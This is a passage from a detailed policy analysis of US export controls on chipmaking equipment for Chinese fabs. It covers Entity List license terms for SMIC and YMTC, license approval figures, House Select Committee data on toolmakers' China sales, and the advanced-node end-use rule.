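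Some entries carry a numbered footnote that extends the license requirement to goods made outside the United States. BIS created Footnote 5 for chip fabs in December 2024 and attached it to sixteen entries, including SMIC, Pengxinwei, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024) explains that a foreign-made tool can meet the footnote's product test by containing a single chip from a plant that uses American equipment. Almost every modern tool contains chips, so the test is very broad. The exemption for Japan, the Netherlands and other allied countries narrows the footnote far more than the product test does.

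The table compares these terms with those of the MEU List.

| | Entity List | MEU List |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Those the entry specifies, often everything subject to the EAR | For China, only the items in Supplement No. 2 |
| What the committee must find | Reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so | That the company is a military end user |
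| License policy | Set separately in each entry | Presumption of denial for China |
| Foreign-made goods | A footnote can bring in certain tools made abroad | No equivalent for Chinese companies |
| Companies not named | Generally not covered | Covered in China if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are military end users |

The freedom to set a license policy in each Entity List entry includes the option of being lenient.

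### SMIC's first terms and the word "uniquely"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set milder terms for SMIC in 2020 than for most of the parties it listed the same day. Of the 77 parties in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), 60 faced a presumption of denial for all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These 60 included 25 research institutes of the state shipbuilder CSSC. SMIC and its ten affiliates also needed a license for all items subject to the EAR, but the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology. BIS reviewed license applications for other items case by case.

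Very few machines are uniquely required for one generation of chips. Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, explains why using a car that can travel at 300 miles per hour. The car needs tires and fuel to reach that speed, but the EAR count as "required" only the technology peculiarly responsible for that performance, which in this case is the engine. The engine still counts as required if it can also run at 50 miles per hour, but it would be *uniquely* required only if it could run at 300 and no other speed.

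An etcher or a DUV immersion scanner that can help make 7 nm chips also works on a 28 nm line, so it is not uniquely required for either. EUV scanners come closest to being useful only for advanced production, but China could not buy those anyway. So the strict part of SMIC's entry covered little that SMIC could otherwise have bought.

BIS did not define "uniquely required," and its informal advice was contradictory. According to Orrick, a senior official told chip companies that an item usable both above and below 10 nm would get case-by-case review. On another occasion, the same official described uniquely required items as ones that could also be used at larger nodes. Officials said they meant to catch only a very limited set of chokepoint technologies. Orrick warned its clients not to rely on any interpretation, because the departments that review applications could still refuse every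 application under case-by-case review.

Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee until January 2025, had feared the opposite. In the committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), he recalled warning that the wording risked producing "few, if any, restrictions on SMIC". The licensing record supports his fear much better than Orrick's caution.

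### Stricter terms for YMTC and the fabs listed in 2024

BIS gave YMTC no such leeway when it listed the company in December 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Add Russian, Chinese Entities to Entity List, Including YMTC* (2022) reported that suppliers would need a license for every item subject to the EAR and that BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS applied the same policy to all 36 parties it added in that round, including Pengxinwei.

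For two years, SMIC faced weaker restrictions than YMTC, even though its alleged military connection was stronger. BIS had listed SMIC over dealings with China's military-industrial complex, and YMTC only over the risk of diversion. Timing may explain most of the difference, since BIS had adopted much tougher controls on the whole Chinese chip industry two months before it listed YMTC. But BIS left SMIC's old terms in place for another two years.

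It finally changed them in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which also listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and Wuhan Xinxin. Wuhan Xinxin is a YMTC subsidiary developing high-bandwidth memory, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. The committee wrote different terms for different fabs, even within one corporate group.

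| Company | License policy after December 2024 |
|---|---|
| SMIC (parent company) | Presumption of denial for everything, except case-by-case review of items for 200 mm wafers in a 200 mm plant |
| SMIC's Beijing, Northern and South China companies | Presumption of denial |
| Seven other SMIC entries | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review in circumstances set out in the advanced-node rule |
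| YMTC | Presumption of denial for everything, as in 2022 |
| SiEn | Presumption of denial for everything |
| SwaySure and Pengxinxu | Presumption of denial for specified advanced and node-agnostic tools; case-by-case review for other items |
| Wuhan Xinxin | Standards of the advanced-node rule; some ordinary tools need no individual license |

The new test for SMIC's parent company is easier to apply than the old one because anyone who visits a plant can see whether it handles 200 mm or 300 mm wafers, while whether a machine was uniquely required for 10 nm chips was a matter of opinion. The new test is also much stricter. The Select Committee notes that fabs widely use 300 mm wafers for chips at about 90 nm and below, so applications to supply SMIC's 28 nm lines, previously reviewed case by case, now face a presumption of denial.

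SwaySure and Pengxinxu have more room to obtain equipment, even though BIS listed them because of the risk that they would help Huawei make advanced chips. The specified tools in their entries include those classified under 3B993 and 3B994, two categories BIS created for node-agnostic equipment that matters to advanced fabs. These categories cover many etchers, deposition machines and ion implanters, as well as the older DUV immersion scanners. An American company can still apply to sell the two fabs less capable machines without facing a presumption of denial.

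Wuhan Xinxin is on the Entity List, but suppliers, including American toolmakers, can still send it tools that are not on BIS's chokepoint lists without waiting for BIS to approve the sale. They can do this under a license exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility, a standing permission that replaces individual licenses. The supplier must notify BIS before shipping, confirm each year how the fab is using the equipment, and monitor the installed machines, and it may not supply advanced-node production. By contrast, the fab's parent company, YMTC, faces a presumption of denial for every item.

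### How often BIS approved sales to SMIC

The most detailed public figures on sales to SMIC come from two toolmakers that the House Select Committee on the CCP did not name. Almost all the license applications date from before the December 2024 change, so BIS reviewed them under the "uniquely required" policy.

| | First toolmaker | Second toolmaker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2021 to December 2024 | January 2021 to September 2024 | |
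| Applications | 196 | 66 | 262 |
| Approved | 110 | 39 | 149 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| Approved, as a share of all applications | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Approved, as a share of those approved or denied | 83% | 89% | 85% |

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. A toolmaker that applied had a slightly better than even chance of holding a license when the committee collected the data. BIS approved more than five times as many applications as it denied.

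The 45 returned applications were neither approved nor denied. BIS may return an application because it is incomplete or because the sale needs no license, but in both cases the supplier has not received the permission it asked for. If returns count as failures and pending cases are left out, the approval rate is 67 percent. A fab building a production line cannot wait indefinitely for an etcher, so if an application stays pending for long, the fab may order from a Japanese competitor, just as it would after a denial.

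These rates are a poor measure of how much useful equipment SMIC received. The companies gave the committee no details of the items, and the published counts come without values, so a license might cover a dozen deposition machines or a box of replacement seals. The second toolmaker usually named many SMIC affiliates in a single application, so the count of 66 may understate the business involved. Toolmakers also had little reason to apply for sales they expected BIS to refuse, which would push the approval rate up. The committee thought the approved exports may have been for older generations of chip and were "very likely not" advanced equipment.

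That last point offers limited reassurance, because many of the machines that help make 7 nm chips do not count as advanced equipment. A license for an etcher at one of SMIC's 28 nm plants would fit the committee's description even if SMIC later moved the etcher to a more advanced line. The public data do not show whether SMIC did this with any licensed machine.

In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied several times for US licenses to send items to its own repair subsidiaries in China together with SwaySure or SiEn. BIS had approved none of those applications when the committee reviewed them. Neither fab was on the Entity List until December 2024. So for part of this period, US approval was easier to get for SMIC, which was on the list, than for two fabs that were not.

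### The $42 billion in licenses

The other well-known figures, which are older and much larger, come from BIS data for November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. In that period BIS approved 188 licenses for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, according to Freifeld and Alper's Reuters article *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) put the approval rate at about 90 percent. McCaul's 2024 letter gives the denial rate as less than 1 percent, and BIS presumably returned the remaining applications.

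SMIC cannot have received close to $42 billion of equipment under these licenses. All of China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, after two years of rapid growth. The value on a license is the most that a supplier may ship under it, often over several years, and suppliers have good reason to ask for more than they expect to sell. These licenses averaged more than $220 million each. The total is a better indication of how little BIS wanted to restrict SMIC than of how much equipment SMIC received.

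BIS objected to the release, saying that the figures captured "an arbitrary snapshot in time" and might mislead industry, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). The objection to the dates is fair, because the period starts more than five weeks before BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. Some suppliers already needed licenses then because of the September 2020 letter, so some of the approvals may have come before the listing. But the toolmakers' figures, which cover about four years, also show BIS approving far more applications than it denied.

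BIS may have become somewhat stricter over time. It denied 11 percent of the first toolmaker's applications and 8 percent of the second's, compared with fewer than 1 percent in the 2021 release. The comparison is rough because the earlier data cover all of SMIC's suppliers, including sellers of chemicals and software, while the later data cover only two equipment makers. BIS also rarely denied applications to supply listed companies in China as a whole. A further release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee shows more than $23 billion in licenses for these companies, with 8 percent of applications denied.

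BIS officials now describe those years as a mistake. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that before the second Trump administration "licenses were being rubber-stamped", even for companies on the Entity List. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said that this had changed dramatically, but he gave figures only for penalties, not for licenses. He also did not mention that the first Trump administration wrote SMIC's lenient terms, or that the Biden administration replaced them seven weeks before leaving office. The written policy for SMIC is now much stricter, but there is no public record of how often BIS still grants exceptions to it.

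### Should BIS license sales to a listed fab at all?

There is a reasonable case for licensing some of these sales. Most of what SMIC makes is older chips for cars, appliances and other everyday products, and a complete cutoff would hurt buyers of those chips without necessarily weakening the Chinese military much. If Tokyo Electron supplies an etcher that an American company is not allowed to sell, SMIC gets its machine anyway and the American company loses revenue it could have spent on research. BIS accepts this reasoning in the Footnote 5 rules. Unless a fab's entry says otherwise, BIS reviews an application case by case when an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function.

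Licensing also gives BIS information. An applicant has to identify the machine and the plant it is going to, and BIS can attach conditions to its approval. Under the exception for Wuhan Xinxin, the fab gets ordinary tools, and in return BIS gets advance notice and yearly reports. BIS learns much less when the fab buys from a supplier outside its jurisdiction.

Critics reply that fabs can too easily move from older to advanced production. The Select Committee argues that Chinese fabs can divert tools that work for both to other plants, or use them to make more advanced chips than regulators expected. SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei by 2023, in the middle of the lenient period. The committee also objects to treating older chips as harmless, since weapons and surveillance systems use them in large numbers.

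On revenue, the committee cites Rick Wallace, chief executive of the toolmaker KLA, who said in 2022 that if customers chose not to invest in China, "they'll move that investment to where they can do it". That is a good answer to fears that total demand for chipmaking equipment will fall. It is weaker when the United States restricts a fab and its allies do not, because the fab can stay where it is and change suppliers.

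The argument for granting licenses is strongest for spare parts and for machines going to a 200 mm plant, where the risk of helping advanced production is small and SMIC can often find another seller. It is much weaker for a 300 mm etcher that would work equally well on a 7 nm line. The December 2024 terms for SMIC make roughly this distinction. BIS has the applications, so it could show how many of its earlier approvals would not have met those terms, but the figures that Congress has published do not show which machines or plants the licenses covered.

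## How much equipment do restricted fabs buy, and from whom?

In 2024, the five toolmakers sold about $5 billion of equipment and services to Chinese companies that were already on a US government list. They sold at least $12 billion to companies that were on a list by February 2025, many of which were not yet listed when they bought. Both figures are based on data from the House Select Committee on the CCP, whose investigation produced the most detailed public account of the toolmakers' Chinese customers.

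### How the committee gathered its data

The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to all five toolmakers in November 2024, asking for details of their sales to China. Lam missed its deadlines, which the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat called "unacceptable" in a public statement the following February, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). All five companies had supplied data by October 7, 2025, when the committee published *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), which credited them all with cooperating.

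The investigation lasted 11 months and used each company's sales figures for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Staff also searched corporate records and open sources. They sent each toolmaker summaries of the findings about it and incorporated its comments where they thought that appropriate.

The committee's "restricted entities" include known affiliates of listed companies and companies that are only on the Pentagon's or the Treasury's list, so some of the sales it counts may not have needed a license. The committee did not allege any illegal sales, but it also did not assess whether the toolmakers complied with the law. Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

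Outsiders cannot check most of the figures. The House Select Committee on the CCP keeps the underlying documents on file and assumed that the companies' data were accurate. The annual figures also cover different periods. Tokyo Electron's fiscal year ends in March, Lam's and KLA's in June, Applied's in October and ASML's in December, and one company supplied calendar-year data. A machine shipped in the summer of 2024 could therefore count toward 2024 at one company and 2025 at another. Where the committee had figures for only part of a year, it scaled them up to a full year for comparison, which is risky because a few large orders can change a quarter's results.

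Currency conversion adds a smaller error. The committee converted ASML's sales at $1.14 to the euro, but the euro averaged about $1.08 in 2024, so its dollar amounts for ASML that year are roughly 5 percent too high. The committee used the same exchange rate for every year, so the error doesn't affect the growth rates.

### What China bought in 2024

Chip plants in China spent $38 billion with the toolmakers in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. That was 39 percent of the toolmakers' combined worldwide revenue, compared with about a quarter in 2022. The total presumably includes spending by some plants that foreign companies such as Samsung own in China.

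All five toolmakers depended heavily on China. The percentages in the table's second column come from *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the dollar amounts come from the full report.

| Toolmaker | China's share of 2024 revenue | 2024 sales to companies already on a list |
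|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | $1.23 billion |
| Lam Research | 42% | Included in the US total below |
| KLA | 41% | Included in the US total below |
| Applied Materials | 36% | Included in the US total below |
| ASML | 36% | $2.98 billion |
| Three US toolmakers together | | $786 million |

State-owned companies accounted for $26.2 billion, or 69 percent, of the spending in 2024, up from $9.5 billion, or 42 percent, in 2022. The committee counts a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately owns at least 50.1 percent of it. State-owned companies' purchases rose by $16.7 billion while total Chinese spending rose by about $15 billion, so other Chinese buyers spent somewhat less on equipment in 2024 than in 2022.

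The committee describes these state-owned buyers as under the direct command of the Chinese Communist Party. That may fairly describe who ultimately controls them, but it is not evidence that they do military work. A city-owned car-chip factory counts as state-owned just as SMIC does. The figure is better evidence that government money, and not only demand for chips, was supporting the expansion.

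Some toolmakers gave the committee a more ordinary explanation for the growth. They said that customers outside China cut spending in 2023, and that they made up the lost revenue by shipping backlogged orders from 2021 and 2022 to customers in China. The toolmakers' combined revenue from outside China did fall between 2022 and 2024, which is consistent with this explanation. But it explains only the timing of the shipments, not why Chinese fabs wanted the machines or how they could pay for them.

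### The customers that all five toolmakers share

Eight companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Five of the eight were restricted entities:

- SMIC, through its Beijing company
- YMTC
- SwaySure
- Pengxinxu
- SiEn

Four of the five toolmakers also had other SMIC companies among their top customers. CXMT bought from four of the five. Its sister company Changxin Jidian, which the committee did not count as a restricted entity, bought from all five. Pengxinwei, which BIS listed in December 2022, was a top customer only of ASML and Tokyo Electron.

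The committee did not publish how much each fab bought, so a place in the top 30 could mean billions of dollars of orders or fairly little. The overlap among the five toolmakers' customers is more informative than the rankings, because no single toolmaker can equip a fab. A fab that buys from all five can get nearly everything it needs, except the machines that governments have barred from China altogether.

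BIS listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn in December 2024, after fiscal 2024 had ended for four of the toolmakers. Almost all of the three fabs' purchases during the period therefore came before BIS listed them.

### Companies already on a list and companies listed later

The committee measured sales to restricted companies in two ways. The narrower measure counts a sale only if the customer was on a list when it bought. The broader one counts all sales to any company that was on a list by February 2025, including sales made before it was listed. An etcher that Lam shipped to SwaySure in March 2024, for example, would count only under the broader measure.

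On the narrower measure, the three American companies sold $786 million in 2024, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Together, that is just under $5 billion, or about 13 percent of the $38 billion. ASML and Tokyo Electron made 84 percent of these sales, although they received less than half of China's total spending with the five toolmakers.

On the broader measure, restricted companies provided 45 percent of four toolmakers' combined revenue from China between 2022 and 2024. The committee left out Applied, which had used a November 2024 list and had not included listed companies' affiliates.

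| | On a list at the time of sale | On a list by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers covered | All five | ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron |
| Period | 2024 | 2022 to 2024 |
| Share of China revenue | About 13% | 45% |

The two percentages cover different companies and years, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. Figures for individual toolmakers are easier to compare. In 2024, Tokyo Electron got 21 percent of its China revenue from companies that were already on a list, and 51 percent from companies that were on one by February 2025. The gap was wider at Lam, where the figures were 7 and 59 percent. The committee suspects that Lam had moved some sales to fabs that BIS had not yet listed.

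The committee did not publish a dollar total for 2024 on the broader measure, but its other figures give a rough minimum. Lam sold $3.7 billion of equipment to companies that were on a list by February 2025. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to those companies were 19 percent of their combined worldwide revenue, or between $8 billion and $9 billion. Excluding any sales by KLA or Applied, the total is at least $12 billion, about a third of all Chinese spending with the five toolmakers.

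The 13 percent figure is the better guide to toolmakers' sales to companies that the US government had already publicly identified as a concern. But it overstates how much got past US export controls, because BIS had approved many applications to supply SMIC, and ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly did not need US licenses. The data also combine new machines with parts and servicing, and do not separate advanced fabs from older ones.

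The 45 percent figure is more useful for judging what the restricted fabs now own, since listing a company does not remove the machines it has already installed. It is a poor basis for blaming the toolmakers, because SwaySure and SiEn were not yet on the Entity List in early 2024. The committee replies that many of these companies were probably already doing the things that later put them on a list. This is plausible, and the committee's leaders had named all three of the late additions in an October 2024 letter to the Commerce Department. But the committee's point is a stronger criticism of how slowly the government listed companies than of the toolmakers.

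Hindsight also makes the broader figure larger than it would be for a random group of Chinese fabs, because companies that buy billions of dollars of equipment are more likely to attract the government's attention and be listed. Some of those purchases would have been legal even if every listing had come earlier. CXMT's, for example, count toward the 45 percent because the company was on the Pentagon's list, not the Entity List.

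### American sales and foreign sales

American and foreign toolmakers depended about equally on customers that were on a list by February 2025. In 2024, these customers provided 20 percent of Lam's and KLA's combined worldwide revenue and 19 percent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. But those already on a list at the time provided only 2 percent of revenue for the two American companies, compared with 9 percent for the two foreign ones.

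About nine-tenths of Lam's and KLA's sales to this group went to companies not yet on any list, compared with about half of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. This is reasonably good evidence that a listing reduces American companies' sales to a fab, even when BIS grants some licenses. It is also evidence that a listing reduces foreign toolmakers' sales much less.

The committee's figures for change over time are less reliable. It reports that the American toolmakers' sales to companies already on a list fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 3.4 percent of their worldwide revenue to 1.5 percent. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to those companies more than tripled over the same period. But an endnote in the same report contradicts the 56 percent figure, putting the American toolmakers' sales 16 percent higher after two years.

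Applied counted its sales to every company that was on a list in November 2024, whatever year the sale took place. Its 2022 figure may therefore include sales to YMTC from before BIS listed that fab in December 2022, which would make the later decline look steeper than it was. The 2024 figure is much less affected because Applied's fiscal year ended only days before that November. The contrast between American and foreign sales in 2024 is therefore more reliable than the 56 percent decline.

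The committee had little data from after the December 2024 listings. Figures through March and April 2025 suggested that ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the two companies were cutting back, pausing while they adjusted to the new listings, or delivering later in the year.

### China's share of sales since 2024

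The toolmakers' newer financial reports divide revenue by country but not by whether a customer is on a US list, so they cannot be used to update the $5 billion figure. They do roughly show whether China is still as important a market.

China's share of revenue has fallen since 2024 at several of the companies. At ASML, it dropped from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025. In October 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected sales to China in 2026 to "decline significantly" from their very strong level in the previous two years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025).

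Applied reported a similar fall. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that China had provided 28 percent of revenue from systems and services in fiscal 2025 and 25 percent in the last quarter, according to a transcript published by MarketBeat (2025). He said several changes in trade rules had shrunk the market open to Applied. Asianet Newsable put China's share of the company's total revenue at 29 percent, compared with a peak of 45 percent in early fiscal 2024. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that Dickerson also expected Chinese spending on fab equipment to fall in 2026.

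Lam's sales to China rose, however, even as China's share of its revenue fell. China provided 43 percent of Lam's revenue in the quarter ending September 2025. The share was 34 percent in the March 2026 quarter, according to Lam Research (2026), and the company put it at 26 percent for the June quarter. It rose to 35 percent in the September quarter, when China brought in $2.89 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

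OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*, a compilation of Lam's quarterly results, lists revenue from China of $2.28 billion a year earlier. Lam's sales to China therefore grew by 27 percent over the year, even as China's share of its revenue fell by eight percentage points, because sales elsewhere grew faster. Sales to China in the September 2026 quarter were also higher than in any other quarter since at least mid-2021, which makes it hard to explain Lam's Chinese business as a temporary effect of clearing old orders.

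Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, said in October 2025 that China would provide less than 30 percent of revenue in 2026, partly because the new Affiliates Rule would cost the company about $600 million, according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call*. BIS suspended the rule the next month, and China's share was above 30 percent in two of the first three quarters of 2026. The suspension probably helped, but Lam's country totals don't show how much of the revenue came from companies the rule would have covered.

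Despite record sales, Lam told investors in its latest quarterly filing that US licensing requirements had reduced its revenue from China and left it more exposed to foreign competitors. This could be true, since Lam might have sold even more without the controls. The company has said less about the Select Committee's findings. Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) reports that Lam did not answer questions about whether it would change its China strategy.

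Tokyo Electron responded more openly. Mark Dougherty, president of its American unit, said that the industry's sales to China had begun to decline in 2025, partly because of new regulations, and welcomed more coordination between the US and Japanese governments (Reuters, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, 2025). He did not dispute the committee's figures in the remarks Reuters reported.

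Chinese competitors are also taking business from the five toolmakers. A Chinese research firm estimated that domestic suppliers had about 23 percent of the Chinese equipment market by sales value and 35 percent by installations, according to a Korean technology newspaper (이 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang 2026) gives the same installation share for 2025, up from about 25 percent in 2024.

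The gap between the two percentages suggests that Chinese fabs are buying domestic tools mostly for cheaper jobs, though some of it may come from differences in how the firm counted purchases and installations. Foreign companies still made more than three-quarters of sales by value. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese suppliers gained market share in 2025, particularly in ion implantation and in Lam's main businesses of deposition, etching and cleaning. They remained weak in lithography, so they are much less of a threat to ASML for now.

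## How do fabs that are not on the list keep buying?

American toolmakers can sell most of their products to an unlisted Chinese fab without a license, as long as the fab makes only older chips. Two rules restrict sales to Chinese fabs, listed or not. One covers a few dozen kinds of advanced tool going anywhere in China. The other covers almost anything going to a plant that makes advanced chips, and the toolmaker has to work out what the plant makes.

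### Which sales still need a license

The country-wide controls apply whatever a fab claims to produce. In December 2024, BIS extended them to more tools, including machines that clean one wafer at a time and dry it with carbon dioxide, and machines that fill tiny contacts with pure tungsten.

The other rule is section 744.23 of the EAR, the advanced-node end-use rule. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a supplier to get a license for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. A spare part for a 28 nm line needs a license if the same facility also makes 14 nm chips. No license exceptions apply. The rule does not cover packaging and testing unless those steps change the chip's technology level.

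BIS reviews applications to supply Chinese-owned plants under a presumption of denial. It presumes approval for plants in China that belong to companies from the United States or partner countries such as South Korea. For some Chinese-owned plants, it reviews applications case by case when a foreign-made product does the same job and does not fall under the rule. Lam therefore has a better chance of getting a license for an etcher if Tokyo Electron sells an equivalent one that needs no US license.

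Under section 744.23, a supplier that does not know whether a Chinese chip plant makes advanced chips needs a license to send it chipmaking equipment or the related materials, software and technology. To ship without that license, the supplier needs some basis for believing that the plant makes only older chips. The military end user rule is less strict, since a supplier that sees no warning signs can generally go ahead.

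A companion rule covers foreign-made goods that are outside the EAR. American companies need a license to deliver such goods to a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, or to service them there, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (text in force in August 2026). So an American toolmaker cannot avoid the end-use rule just by shipping an etcher it built in Malaysia.

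The limits on individual Americans are looser. An American citizen who works for a company based in the United States or a partner country does not need a separate license. The exemption makes little difference at Lam, which needs a license itself. But ASML and Tokyo Electron can send American engineers to service foreign-made machines in an advanced Chinese plant without a license under this rule.

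BIS has left this arrangement for tools largely unchanged since early 2025. Its latest major chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and covers overseas data centers, chip exports and foundries. The rule's summary includes no new limits on selling tools to unlisted fabs.

### Judging what a fab makes

In its guidance on the companion rule, BIS tells companies to consider public information, the product's capability, market data and the customer's end-use statements. Companies can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular fab.

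These checks work best at an established plant, where engineers can see what is being made. A new plant buys most of its equipment before it makes anything, so the supplier has to judge a plan. A toolmaker that knew the plant would soon make 14 nm chips could hardly deny having "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. But the buyer can easily say that it intends to start at 28 nm, and an outsider will struggle to disprove it.

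The rule also applies to a facility rather than a whole company. If a chipmaker runs an advanced plant and an older one, its suppliers need a license under this rule only for the advanced plant. BIS's December 2024 warning addresses the most obvious problem, connected buildings, but does little about separate plants across the street from each other, even though the same company can move staff, wafers or machines between them.

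Whether a memory plant counts as advanced can depend on exactly where BIS sets the threshold. When BIS rewrote its DRAM thresholds, a plant could have become advanced under the rule without changing its products.

A fab can also change its production after the machines arrive. The end-use rule depends on what the supplier knew at the time of export, so a sale that was lawful then remains lawful. The fab itself may need a license for the change, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same country. That would include moving an American etcher from 28 nm to 7 nm work. But a Chinese fab has little reason to apply for a license that BIS would presumptively refuse. Once the toolmaker learns of the switch, it needs a license to send more parts or service the machine, which is probably the most useful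 pressure the rule creates.

In December 2024, BIS issued eight new red flags to help suppliers spot suspicious requests. *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2024) lists them. One is a "technology mismatch", in which a fab that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones. Another is a request to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work. A mismatch is a good warning when a fab orders a machine it has no use for, but it doesn't help when the same machine suits both older and advanced production.

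### Tools that suit both old and new chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew about this problem and accepted part of it. When it created categories 3B993 and 3B994 for node-agnostic tools, BIS reasoned that these tools "do not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial". It moved seven kinds of equipment into 3B993 from the stricter category 3B001.

The categories can differ only in degree. One country-wide control covers etchers that switch gases within 300 milliseconds and have at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. The looser category covers similar etchers that switch within 500 milliseconds and have at least 10 elements. Etchers that meet only the looser thresholds are less capable, but BIS still considers them helpful for advanced production.

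Some of the tools in 3B993 are closely connected to advanced memory. DRAM stores each bit in a tiny capacitor, and as the cells shrink, the capacitor has to become narrower and deeper. One entry covers machines that etch holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Another covers machines that line even deeper structures with insulating material, at proportions BIS calls characteristic of advanced DRAM. An American company can send these machines to an unlisted fab without a license if it knows the fab makes only older memory.

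Lithography gives the best evidence of how buyers responded. In late 2023, the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its most capable immersion scanners to China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for two of those models then fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said the scanners were for fabs making older chips. This may be true of many of the scanners, but the 1980i can also help make 7 nm chips, and the sales figures do not show where each one went.

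BIS defends the lighter treatment by arguing that the world depends on China for many ordinary chips and that requiring a license for every etcher would disrupt their production. It designed the controls to affect advanced chips "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", and acknowledged that narrow controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

### CXMT and its sister company

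CXMT was still not on the Entity List in October 2025. When BIS has not listed a major fab like this one, much depends on the end-use rule. BIS's December 2024 measures covered another Chinese DRAM maker, Fujian Jinhua. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) names it alongside SwaySure and Pengxinwei.

CXMT appears to have remained off the Entity List since then. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) reports that the company sued the Defense Department in August 2026. YMTC, which is on both lists, has also sued the Commerce Department. *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton was calling for a US ban on CXMT in November 2026. Neither CXMT's choice of defendant nor Cotton's call is proof, but both would be a little odd if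 BIS had already listed the company.

BIS has not publicly explained the omission, so the three possible reasons given here are guesses. It may have thought a listing unnecessary, because the end-use rule already requires a license for anything American that goes to an advanced DRAM plant. It may also have wanted to avoid straining a trade truce by listing one of China's most important chipmakers. The third possible reason is the global memory shortage, which CXMT hopes to turn into overseas growth (Wang, 2026, *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*). Cutting off a large producer's equipment could make the shortage last longer.

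If BIS listed CXMT, suppliers would no longer have to decide which of its plants were advanced, because the license requirement would cover the whole company. BIS could also add Footnote 5, which extends the requirement to certain foreign-made tools. But the end-use rule stops applying to a company that has Footnote 5, and the terms of its Entity List entry, which may be more lenient, apply instead. SwaySure's entry, for example, allows case-by-case review of less capable equipment, for which the end-use rule might have required a presumption of denial. If BIS wrote a similar entry for CXMT, licenses for some items could become easier to get.

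Changxin Jidian, a Beijing company that is not on the list, bought from all five toolmakers. It has the same ultimate owner as CXMT, Changxin Technology Group. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded from corporate records and the toolmakers' documents that the two companies support each other's work and undermine the purpose of the controls.

Common ownership makes cooperation likely, but whether American suppliers need a license depends on what Changxin Jidian's own plant makes. If it makes advanced DRAM, they need one, just as they do for CXMT. If it makes older memory, they can ship it most tools without one, even if what its engineers learn from those tools is useful to CXMT. The committee does not specify in its account which kind of memory the plant makes, or show that any tool moved between the two companies.

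According to some estimates the committee cites, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is one of the main limits on China's output of AI chips. CXMT plans to make more of this memory. In October 2025 the committee recommended putting CXMT on the Entity List.

### The Huawei-linked fabs

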